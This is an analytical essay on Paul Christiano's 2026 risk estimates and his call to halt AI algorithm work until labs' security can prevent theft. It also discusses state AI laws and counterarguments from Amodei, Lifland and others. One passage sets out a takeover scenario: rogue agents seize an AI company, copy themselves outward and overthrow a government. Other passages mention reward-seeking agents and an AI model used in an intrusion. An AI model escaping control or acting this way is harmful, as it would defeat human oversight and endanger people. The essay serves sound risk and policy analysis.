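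Anthropic could afford a longer pause in training than this. In 2023 it promised to manage its finances so that it could pause if necessary, but the governance commitments in its current policy don't include that promise. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. But it had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, and told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless AI took over more of the research. With those obligations, Anthropic could survive a few months without a new model much more easily than a few years.

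Christiano predicted that the policies would make pauses more likely. Three years of planning for pauses may have done this by making it normal for a company to say that its next model must wait for better protection. Anthropic already had the tests, staff and vocabulary, so it could still follow the old pattern after the written promise was gone. Another possible explanation is that public alarm and the Hugging Face attack caused the slowdowns in 2026, and that the companies would have slowed down without the policies. This explanation fits OpenAI's pause in training better, while the first fits Anthropic's delay, though Anthropic may also have been responding to the pressure of that autumn. No clear case supports Christiano's narrower prediction that a published condition would itself cause a pause when protection fell behind.

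### Did the policies lead to laws?

Christiano had expected voluntary policies to make effective regulation easier. Three state laws now cover much of the same ground:

| Law | In force | Main requirements for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
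| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls Illinois's audit requirement the first of its kind in any state. The requirement is a step towards the outside checks that Christiano found missing in 2023.

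Early AI rules clearly resemble companies' safety policies. Anthropic says the principles behind its policy and others like it helped to inform those rules, including the European Union's code of practice. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, likewise describes such frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Lawmakers who wanted companies to publish a safety framework could point to companies that already had. Christiano had correctly predicted this effect.

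It is unclear whether these laws are the effective regulation Christiano wanted. He had wanted governments to restrict training itself until protections improved, but the laws mainly require developers to publish, report and submit to audits. Developers still largely decide for themselves what would make a model too dangerous. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than a hundred-thousandth of the cash Anthropic had on hand. In February 2026, Anthropic complained that safety had gained little ground in the federal government.

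Simeon Campos had warned that lawmakers would copy a weak version of the companies' policies. The laws fit his prediction about as well as Christiano's. States adopted the published framework, which the companies had shown to be practical, just as the companies were making their promises to stop depend on what other companies did. A stronger law may also have had no chance of passing, in which case the policies helped states get some law rather than none. Nobody can observe what states would have done without the policies.

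Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own, but Amodei now wants the government to impose pauses. According to ABC News, he called for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security also improve. This would apply Christiano's conditional pause to every developer by law. Lifland supports giving the government that power, but doubts that anyone can judge the risks well enough for capability thresholds to be the main way to slow AI down. He would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research, because regulators can measure it without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

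## Why did he raise his estimates and call for a halt in 2026?

Christiano raised his estimates mainly because AI systems were doing more and more AI research, which he thought could produce superintelligence within a year. He called for a halt because he expected that developers would need to slow down during that process, and thought they couldn't do so safely while a rival could steal their methods and race ahead. He proposed only that AI companies stop improving the algorithms they use for pretraining and reinforcement learning until their security was good enough to prevent theft.

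He made this case in his September statement on joining OpenAI's board, in three lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November, and in an interview that Patel published on 16 November. According to Constantin, Christiano stressed in the interview that he was speaking as a private citizen and not reporting the board's views.

### The figures and their conditions

| Date (2026) | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate |
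|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| 9 September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
| 9 November | AI takeover | Three years | Companies build AI as fast as they can | "something like a coin flip" |
| 16 November | AI takeover | One year | None stated | About 10% |
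| 16 November | AI takeover | One year | Developers go full speed ahead without precautions that slow them much | "significantly more than" 10% |
| 16 November | Superintelligence | One year | Development does not slow | About 1 in 3 |

"All things considered" means that the September figures account for whatever developers and governments are likely to do about the danger. Christiano gave them in a footnote to state his beliefs and convey roughly how big he thought the problem was. He did not claim to have a model that produced precise or stable estimates.

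Christiano's estimate of even odds applies only if developers build AI as fast as they can. Wells reports that Christiano hoped the real risk was lower because he hoped governments would sharply slow development, though he added that even with realistic policy responses "the risk remains exceptionally high". Dellinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* that Christiano also said companies such as OpenAI were not going to build as fast as they could.

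As in 2023, some press coverage got the numbers wrong. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, wrongly applied the coin-flip estimate to "the next year or so". Wilkins also attributed to Christiano a 20% chance that within a year people would be dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, gave that estimate, and Dellinger, whose article Wilkins cites, attributes it correctly.

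### How much higher are they?

A constant risk of 4% a year would amount to 11.5% over three years (1 − 0.96³). Christiano put it at 15%, so he expected the annual risk to grow. His two September figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, provided that nothing goes irreversibly wrong before then.

The rise from 4% in September to 10% in November is less definite than it looks, because both figures are rough estimates. Christiano told Patel that the one-year risk was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". That description would just have fitted the September figure too, since 10% is 2.5 times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%. The increase is also smaller than the factor of about three between neighbouring values at the "0.5 significant figures" he claimed in 2023. He had probably become more worried, though, since he told Patel that the prospect of very powerful AI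 very soon had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks".

The November figures are consistent with each other. If AI systems need to be superintelligent to take over, the risk of a takeover within a year can't exceed the 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence, so his full-speed figure for one year must lie between 10% and 33%. A constant yearly risk of about 21% is within that range and adds up to about 50% over three years. The figures also imply that he thinks a superintelligence built within the year would be more than 30% likely to lead to a takeover, since the full-speed risk is above 10%.

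These estimates can't be compared directly with the 22% he gave for an AI takeover in April 2023, because that figure had no deadline. A 15% risk within three years could mean that he now thinks a takeover is more likely, or only that he expects it sooner. For example, if a quarter of superintelligent systems would take over (an invented figure, like the others in this example), and the chance of somebody building one within three years rises from 10% to 60%, the three-year risk rises from 2.5% to 15%, even though the technology is no more dangerous than before. He also assumed for the 22% that people would try to prevent a takeover, whereas for the coin flip he assumes that companies hurry. The most similar estimate from 2023 to the coin flip is his figure of about 50% for a takeover by human-built AI if nobody tried to prevent one, which had no deadline either.

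One remark in Toronto suggests that he also raised his overall estimate. He told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Cancer and heart disease each cause very roughly a fifth of deaths in rich countries, so an AI accident would need at least about a one-in-five chance of killing a typical listener. In 2023 he gave an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people within ten years of powerful AI. The comparison is rough because he may have been counting accidents that fall short of a takeover, and he may have been speaking loosely to a crowd.

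### What changed his mind

In the September statement, Christiano gave two reasons for thinking the danger was close. The first was the automation of AI research. OpenAI had predicted that within 18 months it might have AI capable of doing all AI research. Christiano's own forecast was much vaguer, from several months to several years. Once AI does all the research, each improvement in training yields more and better AI researchers, who then look for the next improvement. He thought that within six months of that point, the field could make more algorithmic progress than it had in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. He believed this almost twentyfold acceleration would result in superintelligence.

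Whether this happens depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose that the first improvement takes six months and that each improvement doubles the amount of research the AI systems can do. If each improvement needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes four and a half months and the third less than three and a half. Progress keeps speeding up until something else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, limits it. If each improvement instead needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third more than thirteen, so there is no explosion. Christiano called the existing evidence "very uncertain" but thought it suggested that the feedback might be strong enough for an explosion.

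His second reason was that developers train agents to pursue reward, and incidents had made him take the resulting dangers more seriously. An intelligence explosion would make these problems worse, because alignment would become technically harder just as failure became more harmful. He noted that many people in the industry already doubted that rapid self-improvement was compatible with safe development, and pointed to a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

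By November he had more evidence. According to Constantin, he cited METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. A mathematical result doesn't make an AI system better at AI research, but in an essay that Smith quotes, Patel argues that the two kinds of work are alike, because an AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and because much of the progress comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields. If Patel is right, AI's rapid rise from poor to excellent at mathematics suggests that it could improve as quickly at AI research. His argument is weakest on checking, because a proof is right or wrong, whereas a new training method may help a small model and fail on a large one, and testing it on the large one takes a great deal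 of computing power.

In Toronto, Christiano described the previous three to six months as "extremely alarming" to people who had been watching closely. He said they had seen roughly what one might expect shortly before something really bad happened.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) presented the September statement as a change of mind by a man who had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and be made safe. He did expect a fairly gradual takeoff, although he had always left room for a sudden one and in 2021 gave a fast takeoff about a 30% chance. But the article overstates his earlier confidence that AI would be made safe, since in 2023 he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. It also quotes his warning that most people could die but omits the condition he attached, which was that somebody builds superintelligence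 without more robust alignment and humanity permanently loses control of it.

His view of how people might die had changed more clearly. In 2023 he told the Bankless podcast that the most likely way was for it to happen after people had already deployed AI everywhere, rather than through an AI that "comes out of the blue and kills everyone" (Fortune, 2023). In the November interview, according to *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), he described something closer to a larger version of the Hugging Face attack. In this scenario, rogue agents inside an AI company gain effective control of it and copy themselves to the outside world. Billions of copies, each more capable than a human, then take control of the infrastructure that depends on the internet and overthrow the US government. Christiano stressed that the timing was highly uncertain, but thought all of this could plausibly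 happen within six to 12 months.

### Why stop work on algorithms?

Christiano objected to improving training methods that spread even in normal times and that somebody could quickly steal. Algorithms are hard to keep secret because researchers talk to one another and change jobs. Stealing them also gives a thief more than copying one model's weights would, because the thief can then build the next model too, given enough chips.

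Christiano was thinking about a decision that developers might soon face. An American company might realise that its newest system is unsafe while it is a year ahead of its nearest Chinese rival. It could stop for nine months to work on the problem and still be ahead. But if the rival stole its methods on the day it stopped, the lead would shrink to two months. The company would then have to choose between continuing with a system it considers dangerous and stopping while its rival continued with one. Gibbs reports that Christiano considered such a dilemma one of the likeliest routes to a very bad outcome. Until the company fixes its security, each improvement it makes is something else the rival could steal.

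Christiano said the companies' security was poor. He told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin reports that the intruders reached the workplace messaging service Slack or OpenAI's shared code, giving them enough access to extract most of the work on algorithms. Patel mentioned a group of researchers who had used Anthropic's model, Claude, to get into OpenAI's internal code. Christiano thought fixing the problem would take at least months, and possibly six to 12.

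In Toronto he proposed something broader, an immediate slowdown that would last until the infrastructure for slowing down later existed. He described it as "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models", and did not mean giving up AI. He thought there was a reasonable chance that within a year or two AI progress would look risky enough for developers to want to slow down. He doubted that they could do it in time, because AI might go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough," he said, according to Gibbs.

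A company that used its existing methods and more chips to train a larger model would break the Toronto rule but apparently not the one in the interview. The two versions may also end at different times. Patel summarises the proposal as a pause until companies can secure their weights and research secrets, while Mowshowitz takes it to last until both security and alignment are ready. Companies could meet the security condition by hiring enough security engineers, but nobody knows how to meet the alignment condition.

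### Is it still a conditional commitment?

| | October 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | A developer's work on more capable models | Improvements to pretraining and reinforcement learning algorithms; in Toronto, also the training of larger models |
| Who stops | Any developer whose protection falls behind | AI companies in general, with OpenAI and Anthropic his main examples |
| What starts the halt | A test shows that a model needs protection the developer lacks | The state of security today |
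| What ends it | The developer has the missing protection | Security can prevent theft |
| Status | A promise that a company publishes in advance | One person's advice |

The halt is still conditional, because development resumes once the protection exists. Christiano was telling companies what to do, not describing a commitment they had made. The largest change is that he no longer wanted developers to wait for a test to show danger before halting, because the methods they were developing could become dangerous if others used them.

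Christiano's call for a halt can be read as applying the earlier rule for pausing to a new case, in which protection has fallen behind and a pause is due. METR's 2023 framework already counted better training methods as scaling, and Christiano already wanted security to come early. But Anthropic's first policy protected model weights and specified when a model would be dangerous enough to require stronger security. A developer could follow such a policy perfectly and still fail to protect the knowledge of how to build the model.

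Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, explains for the AI Futures Project why waiting for a dangerous model may not be enough. Westover criticises a scheme in which companies must stop if outside auditors find their argument for a model's safety unconvincing, comparing it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. Bad actors could also steal a company's algorithms and do harm with them even if the company never builds a dangerous model. Both points count against much of what Christiano defended in 2023 and are close to what he was arguing in 2026.

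His new condition leaves unclear which attackers developers must be able to keep out before the halt ends. The recent intruders were amateurs, but the thief who matters in his argument is a government with its own chips and AI companies. If the halt ends once amateurs can't get in, China may still be able to steal the methods. If it ends only when the most capable states can't get in, six to 12 months looks optimistic, given RAND's judgement that nobody can yet provide such security. A halt of that length makes sense as a way to close the easiest routes and make theft slow and expensive, but it would not guarantee that developers could slow down safely afterwards.

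### Is better security enough without an international deal?

The AI Futures Project agrees with Christiano about stopping soon but expects that much more time will be needed. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States could not gain enough time on its own, even without any theft.

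Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to build superintelligence regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they must to stay ahead.

Christiano also thinks that an acceptable level of risk requires international coordination, so this disagreement is smaller than it first appears. He wanted better security first so that slowing down would remain possible, and a country that can protect its lead has something to bargain with. The two plans differ if alignment turns out to be very hard. With a secure one-year lead, a company could spend up to a year on the problem. Lifland does not believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing with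 high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI systems. If Lifland is right, Christiano's halt would preserve a lead too short to solve the problem.

### Would a halt give away the lead?

Dario Amodei rejects a halt. Two weeks after Christiano's interview, in the essay announcing Anthropic's six-week delay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as Lifland quotes him. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

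Amodei has personally felt the harm that delay can do. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He did call in the same essay for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up, but said that "progress will still seem fast". In November he suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that such a waiting period, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Christiano thought that security alone might need three to six times as long. During the waiting period, people could also keep discovering methods that somebody could steal.

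Christiano's argument begins from Amodei's fear of authoritarian states. If those states can take whatever American companies discover, faster American research speeds them up too. How much of its lead a company would lose by halting therefore depends on how much of its rivals' progress comes from copying. Suppose a company with a six-month lead stops for nine months. A rival that does all its own research would catch up after six months and finish three months ahead. A rival that gets two-thirds of its progress from copying would move at a third of its usual speed once the leader stopped producing ideas, so it would gain only three months and finish three months behind. This ignores older ideas that have yet to leak, which would help the rival for a while. Amodei is right that a halt is dangerous if copying is rare, but the leader loses much less by stopping if copying is common.

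The economics writer Nicholas Decker raises a similar worry about domestic rivals in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by an AI company. He argues that firms can take costly precautions only if they have a lead, and that if the leaders paused, less careful companies would catch up and take greater risks. Decker and Christiano agree that safety depends on having a lead. Decker's point is a good reason to want better security, and also a reason for a company not to stop alone.

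Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause that takes account of this problem. One leading company stops frontier training, and perhaps small-scale capability research too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, moves people to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if others don't follow. Irving argues that getting a company to pause alone isn't always harder than getting it to promise to pause if its rivals do. Such a promise requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about how others will respond, which companies rarely do. Stopping first and watching what happens is simpler. Christiano's halt could work the same way, and the company could keep selling its existing models, which would reduce the cost that concerns Amodei.

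Christiano thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but admitted that few people shared his view. Even if both companies agreed, neither could easily confirm that the other had stopped. In March, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, pointed out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than access to chips. A large training run needs a data centre, whereas a few people can work on a better training method without anyone outside noticing. In September, Christiano had asked the world to judge developers by behaviour it could verify, but outsiders could hardly observe the halt he asked developers for two months later. Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees would help, and a company could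 adopt it during a halt.

Carlsmith's essay also contains a reason to start with algorithms despite this difficulty. As methods improve, each chip can do more, so the chips that escape any future agreement become more dangerous. A treaty limiting computing power would therefore stay effective for longer if the methods in circulation were less advanced.

### What if there is no intelligence explosion?

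Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. As Smith summarises his case, OpenAI's data showed that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in ability should also speed up research by less than the one before, while requiring far more computing power and money. Naam saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. METR's November measurements have made that last claim out of date, at least for Anthropic. The point about diminishing returns still stands, and the economists Garicano and Imas later supported it with their own data. Decker, who accepts that AI poses real risks, sees no realistic way for it to kill everyone within at least the next three years.

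Christiano's estimates are compatible with much of what these objections claim. He gave superintelligence a 1 in 3 chance of arriving within a year even if AI development continued at full speed, so he thought it twice as likely not to arrive. A sceptic who is right about the coming year hasn't refuted him, and would have to be confident that superintelligence won't arrive to dismiss the danger. If the chance were 1 in 30 instead of 1 in 3, and three in ten such systems took over, the risk would still be 1%.

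But the case for a halt depends more on timing than the case for worrying does. Christiano wants developers to stop because better security might take as long to build as superintelligence. If the sceptics are right and superintelligence is five or ten years away, companies could spend the next six to 12 months securing their methods while still improving them. They would lose some secrets in the meantime, but would have years to rebuild their lead before they needed it.
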